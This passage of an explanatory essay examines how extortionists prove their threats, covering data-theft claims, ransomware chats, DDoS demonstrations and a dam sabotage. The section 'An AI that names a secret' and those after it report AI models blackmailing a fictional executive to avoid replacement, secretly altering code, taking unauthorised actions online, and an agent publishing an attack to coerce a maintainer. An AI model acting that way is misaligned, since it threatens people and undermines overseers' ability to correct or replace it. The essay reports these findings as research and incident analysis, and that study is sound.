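In late September 2025, executives at many organisations received emails from senders using the name Clop, an extortion group known for stealing data from many companies at once through flaws in widely used software. The senders claimed to have broken into the company's Oracle E-Business Suite, a set of programs for managing finances, supply chains and customers, and to have copied its documents. As evidence, they offered to show any three files or a row of data that the company asked for, which gave victims part of the choice that the attackers in the Dutch cases had kept for themselves.

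### From possible hoax to confirmed theft

The emails began on 29 September, and at first investigators couldn't tell whether to believe them. In Help Net Security's *Oracle customers targeted with emails claiming E-Business Suite breach, data theft*, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, said Google did not have enough evidence to judge the claims. He added that criminals often imitate groups like Clop to put more pressure on victims. Richard Berkahn, an incident responder covering Australia and New Zealand, thought the claims could well be a hoax.

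Citing the security company Halcyon, Bloomberg's *Oracle Apps Exploited by Hackers in New Extortion Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers demanded up to $50 million in one case. The attackers had also shared screenshots and file lists, but according to Help Net Security, nobody had independently checked them.

The contact addresses in the emails were better evidence of the sender's identity, because they had been on Clop's leak site since at least May. An impostor could have copied them, but any executive who wrote to them would have reached Clop, so the impostor would have earned nothing. The addresses connect the emails to Clop but do not show that Clop had stolen anything from a particular company.

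On 2 October Oracle said that the attackers might have used flaws it had patched in July. Two days later it released an emergency patch for a new flaw. On 9 October Google and Mandiant reported, in *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign* (Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues, 2025), that the attackers had begun exploiting Oracle customers' systems as early as 9 August, seven weeks before the first emails. In some cases they had taken "a significant amount of data".

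According to the same report, the attackers had sent several organisations genuine file listings from their Oracle systems as proof. The data went back to mid-August, which fits the dates of the intrusions. The emails named no price, since extortionists usually wait until a victim makes contact and confirms that they are allowed to negotiate. Clop had not yet named any of the victims on its leak site, but in earlier campaigns it had typically waited several weeks before doing so.

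As in the Dutch cases, a genuine listing didn't show that the sender had copied the files. The intruders could run commands on the Oracle servers, so they could easily have made a list. The finding that data was stolen "in some cases" also left each company that received an email unsure whether its own data had been taken. According to Paubox, Harvard University, Wits University and the airline Envoy Air confirmed in mid-October that the campaign had affected them. The Washington Post also confirmed that the attackers had successfully targeted it.

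### Three files at random

The offer of any three files could have settled the question for a company that wasn't sure. Suppose a company has 100,000 files, and an attacker who has copied 10,000 of them claims to have them all. If the attacker picks three files to show, it can always produce them. If the company picks three at random, the chance that the attacker has all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

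or one in a thousand. In general, an attacker who holds a share *h* of the files can answer *n* random requests with probability *h*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of files the attacker holds | Attacker picks three files | Company picks three at random | Company picks ten at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 50% | 100% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 100% | 51% | 11% |
| 90% | 100% | 73% | 35% |
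| 99% | 100% | 97% | 90% |

As with test decryption, a company can't reliably tell from three requests whether an attacker has 90% of the files or all of them. This matters much less for theft, because someone with 90% of a company's files can do nearly as much damage as someone with all of them. The company most needs to rule out a bluffer with very few files, and three requests are usually enough for that. Even an attacker with 37% of the files would pass only about one time in twenty.

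The total number of files makes almost no difference to how well random requests test an extortionist's claim. *U.S. Government Agency Paid $1M to Data Extortion Group Kairos* (Paganini, 2026) describes a May 2025 case in which a group called Kairos claimed to have 1,602,775 files from an American public body. Three random requests would have tested that claim as well as a claim to 100,000 files. The victim asked for sample files, and in June it paid about $1 million.

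Kairos sent a 238-megabyte list of file names only after it was paid, as supposed proof that it had deleted the data. The list had about 150 characters for each file Kairos claimed to have, a plausible length for a file's name and folders, so it may well have been complete. But as Paganini points out, it was not evidence of deletion. It would have been much more useful before the payment, when the victim could have picked names from it at random and asked for the contents.

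For a database like Oracle's, a row may be a better choice than a file. The company can pick an invoice number at random and ask the extortionists for the supplier, the date and the amount. One row gives away little, and staff can check it against their own records in a minute. If they pick an invoice entered in August, a correct answer also shows that the data doesn't come from an older breach. *Cl0p EXTORTION LURES* (2025), an alert from the University of California, San Francisco, noted that nobody had reported any ransomware in the campaign, so the Oracle victims could still use their own systems to check the answers.

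A real thief who answers such a request loses only the time it takes to find the files, because a private sample, like the one Vastaamo received, doesn't weaken the threat to publish. A bluffer would have to break in again and steal the files.

### Choosing badly

The one-in-a-thousand figure holds only if the company chooses files at random, but people tend to think of their important files first, and thieves look for the same ones. An attacker might have only 10% of a company's files but 80% of its contracts and payroll records. If the company asks for three of those, the attacker can produce all three about half the time.

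A company may also not know what to ask for. The Oracle emails went to executives, who probably couldn't name many files on the server or say how its tables were organised. The problem is worse after a ransomware attack, because staff may have to work from memory or an old backup.

Requesting a particular file can also show the attacker what the company values. Choosing a file at random avoids this. If the chosen file is sensitive, the company can draw again, as long as it doesn't keep drawing until it gets one it expects the attacker to have.

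### The file Trinity couldn't provide

Ransomware.live's *Negotiation Chat* is a conversation between Trinity, a ransomware group demanding $70,000 in bitcoin, and a victim whose servers it had encrypted. The victim first asked for a guarantee that all the files could be restored. It was worried about its virtual disks, which had shrunk from more than a terabyte to 3 gigabytes. Trinity said the disks would be fine and offered to decrypt up to ten unimportant files as a test.

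The victim then asked instead for a readable copy of one particular ZIP archive, giving its full name and folder, because its manager would not consider paying without proof that Trinity had its sensitive data. The request was good in most respects. Trinity could not have answered it with just any file it had, and the victim said the archive contained nothing sensitive, so asking for it revealed little.

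Trinity replied that it didn't lend out valuable files for testing, and told the victim to send one or two small files instead. It also threatened to put the data on leak sites. The victim explained again that it wanted evidence of theft and that Trinity could see the file was harmless. This time Trinity answered, "We can't provide this file to you."

The victim treated this as a reason to pay less. It wrote that it couldn't argue for such a high ransom without proof of stolen data, and that it had backups a few weeks old. It offered $10,000 for the decryption key alone, which would save it some time. Trinity called the offer a joke but agreed to take $10,000 off the price if the victim paid that day. Trinity then accepted a file for test decryption and sent back a link and a password. When the victim still hadn't paid, Trinity withdrew the discount and said the price would rise the next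 day. The chat ends there, with no payment recorded.

It is unclear whether Trinity had the data. Its first reply looks like a misunderstanding, because it answered a request for stolen data with the rules for test decryption. The second reply is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because Trinity was arguing over $60,000 and sending one worthless archive would have strengthened its position considerably. But the archive was in a Downloads folder, which a thief who had copied the company's shared drives might well have skipped. The person in the chat may also have lacked access to files that someone else in the group had stolen.

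A rough calculation shows how much a refusal should count. Suppose half of all attackers who claim theft are telling the truth, and real thieves produce a requested file 60% of the time. Out of 100 attackers, 20 of the 50 thieves and all 50 bluffers would refuse. A company that is refused would therefore be dealing with a thief in 20 of 70 cases, or about 29%. That is a good reason to offer less, as this victim did, but not to assume the data is safe.

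### BlackFile's list (2026)

Trinity's victim would have learned more from the refusal if Trinity had first listed the files it had. A group called BlackFile, which emerged in early 2026, offered to give its victims such a list. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the group phoned employees, pretended to be from the IT department and tricked them into giving up access to their accounts. It then copied data from cloud services such as SharePoint and Salesforce. Google believes it targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK.

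In its typical first email, BlackFile gave the company 72 hours to make contact. It promised to then send a full list of the stolen data and let the company "pick up to 3 files" to verify the claim.

The order matters because once the attackers have sent a list, they can no longer claim that they didn't take a particular file on it. Letting the victim choose freely from the list therefore makes exaggeration risky. Suppose a group has copied 100,000 files and pads its list with the names of 900,000 others that it saw but didn't copy. A victim who picks three files at random will expose the padding 999 times out of 1,000. If the group lists only the files it has, it will pass every time.

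However, letting a victim pick three items from a list can't show that the list is complete. An attacker who wanted to make a second demand later could leave some files off.

They also do not show that the group will publish anything. BlackFile's leak site carried only limited samples and directory listings, and by mid-May Larsen and colleagues had not seen it leak any victim's data in full. BlackFile had also borrowed the name of ShinyHunters, a better-known group, at least once. A victim who received its three files would therefore have known the theft was real but had much less reason to expect a complete leak. Demands usually started in the millions and often fell to the low six figures once the victim engaged.

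### Verifying a claim of theft

Advice to victims mostly agrees with this reasoning. The security company Group-IB recommends asking for actual files, directory listings or samples from specific systems rather than settling for screenshots. It also advises companies to keep their requests narrow to avoid revealing too much about their systems. Jon DiMaggio, a researcher interviewed by Authentic8, wants sample data that the company can confirm is real. He warns that some criminals announce breaches without having any data, because the publicity alone can alarm customers and regulators.

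Companies can also check whether a claim is possible. CISA's *Karakurt Data Extortion Group*, a US government advisory first issued in 2022, describes a group that sent victims screenshots of file trees or, in some cases, copies of stolen files. Karakurt sometimes claimed to have taken far more data than the victim's systems could hold, or data that belonged to somebody else. In other cases the data probably came from an earlier attack by different criminals. Genuine files would not have exposed this last deception, but asking for a recent one might have.

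The British NCSC's *Guidance for organisations considering payment in ransomware incidents* (2024), written with three insurance industry bodies, tells victims to work out for themselves what data was compromised and how sensitive it is. It suggests that they verify the attackers' claims about the nature and amount of the data as well as they can. A company can check the attackers' answers and the findings of its investigation against each other and correct either one. Group-IB notes that forensic evidence may show that the attackers stole less than they claim, which helps in a negotiation.

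Logs can also make a theft look smaller than it was. When BlackFile copied files from Microsoft's cloud services, the logs often recorded the files as accessed rather than downloaded. In one case the group took more than a million files. A company that searched only for downloads might have found very few and dismissed the group's claim as a bluff. A correct answer to three random requests would have been a useful warning that the company had missed something.

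All of this takes time, and the deadline may be only three days away. When the Oracle claims were still in doubt, Berkahn advised organisations that had received an email to prepare as if the claims were true, and to get their response teams and insurers ready. DiMaggio warns that a company can make things worse by treating an unverified claim as fact. A company can follow both pieces of advice by preparing at once and being careful about what it announces before it has checked the claim.

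## Extortion messages that name internal details (2023 to 2026)

A company checking a claim of theft usually discusses it in emails and video calls that an intruder may still be able to see. In spring 2023, extortionists published images of such discussions at Western Digital, an American maker of disk drives.

On 26 March 2023, Western Digital discovered that someone had broken into several of its systems, and it disclosed the attack a week later. The intruders hadn't encrypted anything, but claimed to have taken 10 terabytes of data. They denied belonging to ALPHV, the group that later attacked Change Healthcare, yet a threat against the company soon appeared on ALPHV's leak site. According to a BleepingComputer report carried by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, the intruders warned on 17 April that they would hurt Western Digital until it "cannot stand anymore". They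 then released 29 screenshots of emails, documents and video conferences about the company's response to the attack. One showed the statement the company had prepared for the media, and another showed an email about employees leaking information to the press.

BleepingComputer thought the material looked like Western Digital's but couldn't verify where it came from, and the company declined to comment. On 5 May, Western Digital confirmed that the intruders had copied a database from its online store containing customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The company was still investigating whether the other published material was genuine.

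The intruders had also given the news site TechCrunch a different kind of proof, a file signed with Western Digital's code-signing key. Software makers use such keys so that a computer can check who produced a program. TechSpot's *Hackers claim responsibility for Western Digital data breach* reports that TechCrunch and two outside researchers confirmed the hackers' access to the signing certificate. As with NotPetya, the signature was easy to check and didn't reveal the key. But it also alerted the company, which replied that it had control of its certificates and could revoke them if necessary. Revoking a stolen certificate makes it useless, a remedy companies don't have for stolen emails.

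### How recent the detail is

A genuine internal detail shows that the sender, or whoever supplied the sender, had access at some time after the detail was created. A contract from 2021 could have been stolen that year and passed through several criminals since, but emails about an attack discovered on 26 March must have been taken on or after that date. The screenshots therefore suggest that the intruders could still see Western Digital's internal communications after the company discovered the attack. Mass emails that quote the recipient's real password are the standard example of a genuine detail that doesn't prove access to the recipient's computer, because the sender has usually bought the password from an old breach of some website.

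Kovacs, in *Leaked Files Show Extent of Ransomware Group’s Access to Western Digital Systems*, writes that the screenshots pointed to access until at least 1 April. The next day, Western Digital announced a service outage, having disconnected systems from the internet as a precaution. These dates fit the possibility that the disconnection locked the intruders out, but also the intruders' claim, reported by TechSpot in April, that they were still inside. TechRadar's *Western Digital hackers publish leaked images to taunt storage giant* cautioned that the images didn't necessarily mean the hackers still had access.

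An intruder who was still inside might publish nothing newer because a fresh email would tell the company that someone is reading its mail. The company could then move its discussions to phones and new accounts and look for the way in. Suppose Western Digital's staff thought it equally likely that the intruders were inside or locked out, and that intruders who were inside would reveal something newer only 30% of the time. Seeing nothing newer would lower the chance that they were inside from 50% to about 41%, which is too small a drop to be reassuring.

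An extortionist can also get current details from someone inside the company. One of the published images showed an email about employees talking to the press, and an employee who would send a document to a journalist might send one to an extortionist. A company can investigate this by putting a different harmless detail in each of several channels and checking which one appears in the extortionist's next message.

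### Seventeen organisations

Finding the most telling details in a large collection of stolen files can take a person days. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who gave much of this work to Claude Code, a version of the company's AI model Claude that writes and runs programs. Claude helped the criminal break into networks, copied and sorted the data, analysed victims' finances to choose a ransom amount, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person could now do what might otherwise have taken a team of sophisticated attackers.

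The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme had affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The newspaper took this figure from Anthropic, so its report isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic itself wrote more cautiously that the scheme was "potentially affecting at least 17" organisations in the previous month. It gives the demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one place but says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It doesn't report whether anyone paid.

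The notes quoted exact financial figures and employee numbers, and their threats referred to regulations in the victim's industry. Anthropic published simulated examples instead of the originals. One, apparently written for a defence contractor, lists the kinds of records taken, including contracts and staff pay, names the agencies and competitors that would receive them, and presents the ransom as a fraction of what the company stands to lose. It also provides a file list and offers samples, which are the usual proofs.

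### When tailored proof is cheap

An accurate private figure in an extortion note is evidence of access, whether a person or an AI chose it. A well-informed note also used to suggest that the attackers had read the victim's files closely and understood what would hurt. That inference no longer holds if an AI can write equally well-informed notes for 17 victims while the criminal reads none of their files.

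In the signaling game that Meurs and colleagues used for the Dutch cases, AI reduces the effort a real thief needs to produce proof, so thieves who would once have sent none have more reason to send some. AI can also make bluffing easier. A company's revenue, its executives' names and the regulators it answers to are often public, and an AI can work them into an alarming letter without any stolen data. A victim should judge the note only by the details that an outsider could not have looked up.

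AI may also help attackers decide how much to demand. In the earlier example of proven thefts, an attacker who couldn't tell which companies had sensitive data collected €400,000 on average. If an AI could sort the companies correctly nine times in ten, and the attacker demanded €800,000 from those it classed as having sensitive data and €400,000 from the rest, the average would rise to €560,000. Claiming not to know what the files are worth will help a negotiator less if the attacker has already had them analysed.

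The weakness of this method is that language models sometimes invent plausible details. Anthropic doesn't report that this happened in the 2025 campaign, but it would be easy to miss in a note that nobody checked. If a note contains 20 details and each has a 5% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. A victim who finds a contract number that doesn't exist may decide that the whole claim is a bluff. This would be a mistake if the other 19 details were private and correct, because a bluffer could hardly have guessed them. With only two details in the note, one false one would be a much better reason for doubt.

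The criminal may also be misled about what they can do. One of Anthropic's simulated documents is a report to the criminal after a break-in, listing what the current access supposedly makes possible, including destroying backups and altering customer records. If the AI overstated this and the criminal copied the list into a ransom note, the criminal would unknowingly make threats they couldn't carry out.

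### An AI that names a secret

In the 2025 campaign, a criminal used Claude to extort money. In experiments that Anthropic published the same year, AI models threatened fictional people to avoid being replaced.

Anthropic first reported this blackmail behaviour in May 2025, in tests of Claude Opus 4. According to Fortune (2025), the testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when it read that its replacement was more capable and shared its values.

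In June, Anthropic extended the test to 16 models from several developers. According to VentureBeat, the models had access to company email and could act on their own. *Thought Branches* (2025), which adapted the scenario to study AI reasoning, describes the setup. The model plays Alex, an assistant at the firm Summit Bridge. It reads emails revealing that the chief technology officer plans to shut it down and has a compromising secret. It can think in a private scratchpad before it answers, and it can email employees.

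*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports the highest rate, which NDTV attributes to Claude Opus 4. NDTV also gives rates of 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* lists lower rates from adapted versions of the test, with 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini.

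The model can threaten the executive and prove what it knows just by mentioning his affair. He knows that the affair is real and that few people could know about it, so the model doesn't need to attach any emails. Mentioning it to him doesn't reduce the model's leverage, just as sending Vastaamo a private sample didn't reduce the extortionist's.

The executive learns from the threat that the assistant has read his messages and is willing to use them, which gives him another reason to shut it down, and sooner. He might also be able to cut off its email before it tells anyone, and knowing a secret doesn't prove that the model could still reveal it after that. The experiments measured how often models sent threats, not whether the threats would have worked, since no real executive had to decide whether to give in.

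### Objections to the scenario

The scenario is plainly contrived. The same small set of emails contains both the threat of replacement and the means of resisting it, and the model has few other ways to object. A study by Gomez suggests that this lack of alternatives matters a lot. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) reports that when Gomez gave ten models a channel for raising concerns outside the company's usual chain of command, the blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. However, two of the models also used sensitive information to apply pressure when nothing threatened them or their goals.

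Another objection is that the models were only playing a role. Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now accept much of this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they think that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The Next Web (2026) replies that the harm is the same whether or not the AI is playing a role.

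That is true for anyone who receives such a threat. But if the behaviour depends on how much a prompt resembles a story, the 96% rate in this scenario is weak evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

Hryszko notes that in the original study Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, which counts against the view that it was just going along with an obvious test. Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. In blackmail tests where Claude behaved well and didn't mention being tested, the text still included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic warns that these translations can be wrong, so they are better grounds for distrusting low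 scores than for estimating how far to discount them.

### Results since 2025

Small changes to the test can change the rates enormously. Hryszko ran a simplified version 200 times on each of four models, with a single response in place of a longer interaction, and counted other coercive acts together with blackmail. Claude Opus 4 fell to 2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 41.5%, while Grok-4 scored 5.5% and GPT-4o zero. A few added sentences telling Gemini that its colleagues valued and trusted it reduced its rate to 19%. (Hryszko compares these results with rates of 79% to 96% across the original 16 models, but that range leaves out the low scorers.)

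Newer Claude models do much better on the original test. The Next Web reports that every one since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. Kutasov and colleagues explain how the training changed, using experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 in which they averaged three tests, one of them on blackmail:

- Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining a similar temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.
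- Training on examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%.
- Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice worked as well as the best of these, with far less data.

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios built like the test, so their zeros may partly reflect that practice. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models, which had not trained on scenarios like the test. The later models' zeros are therefore better evidence of good behaviour, although those models may also be better at recognising the test.

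Other developers' models have not all improved. *TrustMI* (2026), an October study of how assistants trust their users, ran the blackmail scenario on six models that anyone can download. Before the researchers altered its internal activity, Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of runs, and the other five never did. Because the samples were small, Qwen's true rate could be anywhere from 57% to 89%, and the other models' true rates could be as high as about 13%.

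Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), looked for different failures in newer models from six developers. Some models secretly altered code or helped a user hide fraud. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and they warn against using the rates to rank models.

### Outside the simulations

In two incidents in 2026, AI models acted outside a simulation. The first began as a test of cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, without its usual cyber safeguards, and that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute was not testing blackmail, but the incident shows that a model's actions in a test can reach the outside world.

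The other incident happened outside any test. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Lynch and colleagues report that the agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. They describe the agent as autonomous, so this is much closer to an AI acting for itself than the 2025 campaign was. It differs from the blackmail in the experiments, where the model offers silence in return for what it wants, because the agent published first and could then offer at most to take the article down.

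## Demonstration attacks on websites and physical systems

An extortionist who hasn't stolen or encrypted anything can still threaten to knock a company off the internet. The usual method is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send a website or network so much useless traffic that real visitors can't get through. The extortionist has no files to decrypt or stolen data to show, but can launch a small attack in advance as evidence of the threat.

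### Half an hour of traffic

In August 2020, companies around the world began receiving emails that announced a demonstration attack. CERT-FR's *Warnings against extortion under threat of DDoS attacks*, a French government bulletin, reproduces one. The senders called themselves Lazarus, the name of a notorious hacking group, and demanded 20 bitcoin (about $200,000) within seven days. To prove this was "not a hoax", they said they would immediately attack a few unimportant addresses for 30 minutes without causing any damage. They said the real attack would peak at over 2 terabits (2,000 gigabits) per second.

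Many of these demonstrations did take place. *DDoS Extortion Examination*, by Akamai, a company that protects websites against such attacks, notes that many extortion campaigns never go beyond a letter, but this campaign included frequent "sample" attacks. In *High-Profile DDoS Extortion Attacks*, Dobbins and Bjarnason (2020) report that the sample sometimes came before the email. They recorded volumes of 50 to 200 gigabits per second, at most a tenth of the capacity the senders claimed.

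The larger attack often didn't follow. CERT-FR had not seen any of the threats carried out after a victim refused to pay, and Akamai's *Ransom Demands Return* (2020) reported the same on 24 August. An earlier wave in New Zealand used the same 30-minute demonstrations, and CERT NZ's *DDoS extortion campaign targeting financial sector* (2019) found no evidence that those senders carried out their threats either. Dobbins and Bjarnason reported that in many cases nothing happened after the deadline, but in some the attackers persisted and also attacked the victim's internet provider.

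Nobody seems to have published a count of how many victims refused to pay and then suffered the full attack, but the share was probably small. According to an FBI alert seen by BleepingComputer, the campaign threatened thousands of organisations. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that more than 100 had been attacked by February 2021, and that figure may include demonstrations.

Paying may have made no difference. CERT-FR points out that the senders, like the WannaCry attackers, gave several targets the same bitcoin address, so they couldn't tell who had paid. The campaign still appears to have earned several hundred thousand dollars.

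Around New Year, the senders wrote again to companies that had not paid. The new letters began, "Maybe you forgot us, but we didn't forget you." Radware's *Ransom DDoS Campaign* (2021) concluded that the letters came from the original senders, because the press had never named these companies, so nobody else would have known whom to remind. The senders may have kept track of payments, but if almost nobody had paid, they could have written to everyone on their list and reached mostly the same companies.

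### The New Zealand stock exchange

On Tuesday 25 August 2020, the day after Akamai's reassuring update, attackers flooded the website of NZX, which runs New Zealand's stock exchange, with traffic. The site became too slow to post the company announcements that financial regulations required it to post, so NZX halted trading with an hour of the session left. On Wednesday it halted trading again, from about 11:24 am to 3 pm, according to its memo *Connectivity Issue* (2020). The attacks stopped trading on four days in all.

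The flood did so much damage partly because NZX treated its website as an essential part of the market. Once it had a backup arrangement for the website, it no longer needed to halt trading, according to a summary of an independent review that NZX (2020) published. The reviewers called the attacks unprecedented for New Zealand. The Financial Markets Authority (FMA), the country's regulator, was more critical. Wright (2021), in *Regulator slams NZX DDoS failure*, quotes its findings that NZX couldn't withstand even the weaker early attacks and that adequate crisis planning could have avoided the halts. iTnews' *Watchdog rips into NZX for repeated tech fails* adds that the regulator considered the attacks foreseeable because the government had warned about them in November 2019.

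Telenor Norway, a telecommunications company, did much better that October. The attackers sent up to 400 gigabits per second at its network for three hours but disrupted service for only about an hour. The company had invested heavily in its defences, and its security team recognised the pattern because it had written about NZX in the company newsletter a few weeks earlier. The attack was twice as large as any that Dobbins and Bjarnason had recorded by early September. The attackers could therefore do more than their earlier demonstrations had shown, though 400 gigabits per second was only a fifth of what they claimed.

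The senders used the NZX outage as part of their proof to later victims. Their emails suggested searching the news for the exchange and added, "You don't want to be like them, do you?" Anyone could confirm the outage, but mentioning it didn't prove that the senders had caused it. Maze's leak site was stronger evidence because Maze controlled it. The senders were already using other groups' names, and Akamai had noticed copycats imitating their letters. CenturyLink thought the unusual length of the NZX attack might mean that a different group was responsible.

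### From a small attack to a large one

A half-hour demonstration proves that the sender can produce or buy half an hour of traffic. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that a site seized by US authorities in September 2026 had sold attacks for €25 to €19,999. The cheapest attacks presumably wouldn't match the demonstrations of 2020, but they might slow a poorly protected website.

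Suppose that out of 100 people who threaten a large attack, 60 can't attack at all, 35 can manage only a small attack, and 5 can do what they threaten. If everyone who can attack gives a demonstration, 40 people will give one, including the 5 who can deliver the large attack. A demonstration therefore raises the chance that the threat is real from 5% to 12.5%. It rules out the 60 who can't attack, but the 35 who can manage only a small attack can give one as easily as the 5 who can deliver the large one.

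A company that watches the demonstration closely can also learn which server is exposed and what kind of traffic to expect, and then has several days to prepare. CERT NZ found that the senders had looked for a back-end server, which companies often leave outside their DDoS protection. Akamai thought that automated controls could stop more than 90% of the attacks in this campaign, and that a company with the right defences could treat many of the threats as bluffs. But a network that copes with 50 gigabits per second may still fail at 400.

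Extortionists may carry out a threat even if they haven't demonstrated that they can. In May 2026 someone demanded a small cryptocurrency payment from SiteHost, a web hosting company in New Zealand, and gave it 15 minutes. SiteHost's *Incident report* (2026) describes no demonstration beforehand. The company refused, and the largest attack in its 22-year history began just before midday and didn't subside until the next morning. New Zealand's NCSC describes another case, in which a health organisation suffered a high-volume attack early one morning in April 2025 and received the extortion email only later that day. The organisation already knew that its services could be disrupted, but the senders still had to show that they were responsible.

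### A valve at Bremanger

On 7 April 2025, hackers took control of a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. They opened a valve and released 500 litres of water per second for four hours before anyone detected and stopped the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). The total was

500 × 3,600 × 4 = 7,200,000 litres,

or about three Olympic swimming pools. Nobody was hurt. Water Power Magazine reports that the water level was well below flood capacity and that the dam mainly serves fish farming. The hackers may have got in through a weak password, according to local media reports cited in SOFX's *Norway accuses Russian hackers of dam cyberattack*.

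A three-minute video, reportedly watermarked with the name of a pro-Russian group, appeared on Telegram the same day. The authorities aren't sure which group carried out the attack, according to Wikipedia's *Bremanger dam sabotage*. In August, Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's police security service, officially blamed Russian hackers for the first time. She said they wanted to cause fear and "demonstrate what they are capable of", according to Hackread's *Norway Blames Pro-Russian Hackers for Dam Cyberattack*. The Russian embassy reportedly denied any involvement (Whittaker, 2025, *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for hijacking dam*).

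Nobody is known to have demanded money, so we can't learn from Bremanger whether a victim would pay after such an attack. The attack did give the dam's owner excellent evidence that someone else had controlled the valve, because the owner could check that it had opened without permission. The public had only the video until the authorities confirmed the attack. A watermark is weak evidence of who was responsible, since anyone with the footage can add one.

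The water and the video didn't show what else the hackers could have done. They may have limited themselves to one valve because they wanted a harmless demonstration or because they couldn't reach anything else, and the owner would have seen the same 7.2 million litres either way. The attack also didn't show that the group could control any other dam, let alone one that produces electricity.

The owner learned more from the attack than the public did. It learned that an outsider could operate the valve and that its monitoring could miss an open valve for four hours. If a weak password had let the hackers in, the owner could change it in minutes, and they would lose the control they had just demonstrated unless they had another way in.

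### Weapons that work only in secret

Demonstrating a break-in can make it harder to repeat, because break-ins often rely on a flaw that the owner hasn't noticed, and a demonstration gives the owner a reason to look for it. By contrast, an attacker can still use the private key after a test decryption, and can reuse the machines that send a traffic flood.

States face the same problem with their cyberweapons. Libicki (2013), in *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, starts from the premise that a country can deter others only if they have a good idea of what it could do to them. A country can parade its missiles without making them less dangerous, but cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate this way. Libicki (2009) had already written in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* that cyberattacks "deplete themselves quickly".

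According to ClearanceJobs' *Hacking for Changing* (2013), Libicki's study lists three purposes of brandishing: to declare a capability, to suggest that its owner might use it in particular circumstances, and to indicate that this would really hurt. The senders of the 2020 emails attempted all three. They declared their capability with a half-hour attack, set a deadline after which they would use it, and mentioned NZX to suggest how much it would hurt. The Bremanger hackers clearly achieved only the first purpose, since they announced no conditions and the water they released did little harm.

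The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied the choice between revealing secret military capabilities and keeping them hidden. *Conceal or Reveal* explains that an adversary who discovers a capability may be able to counter it, but one who never learns about it won't be impressed. Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine deters nobody because the Soviet Union hasn't told anyone about it yet.

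Most earlier scholars thought that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long argue that this does not always hold in long peacetime rivalries, and that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if they doubt that the adversary can develop countermeasures.

A simple model shows how this applies to an extortionist who has secret access to a company's systems. Suppose that an attack would cost the company *L* and that paying would reliably prevent it. If the company thinks the extortionist can carry out the attack with probability *a*, it should pay at most *aL*. A demonstration raises this probability to *a*′, but it also gives the company a chance *s* of closing the way in before the deadline. The company should now pay at most *a*′(1 − *s*)*L*. This is more than before only if

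*s* < 1 − *a*/*a*′.

The condition has the same form as the limit on Royal Mail's test files. If a demonstration by an unknown extortionist can raise the company's estimate from 10% to 90%, it pays off as long as the company's chance of fixing the flaw in time is below 89%. If the company already believes a well-known group with 60% confidence, that chance has to be below one third for a demonstration to pay off. Established attackers therefore have less reason to demonstrate a secret capability. Libicki (2018) similarly argues in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* that the threat of a cyberattack is inevitably part of US deterrence as long as other countries understand that the United States is capable of impressive cyber operations.

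### When a demonstration costs little

NZX protected itself against the immediate attacks fairly quickly by moving its servers and hiring Akamai, but its wider problems took much longer to fix. The FMA's *NZX Market Operator Obligations Review 2021* (2021) records that the regulator approved a plan on 6 May 2021, more than eight months after the outage, that covered staffing and crisis management as well as technology. In June 2022 the FMA (2022) announced that NZX had successfully implemented the plan.

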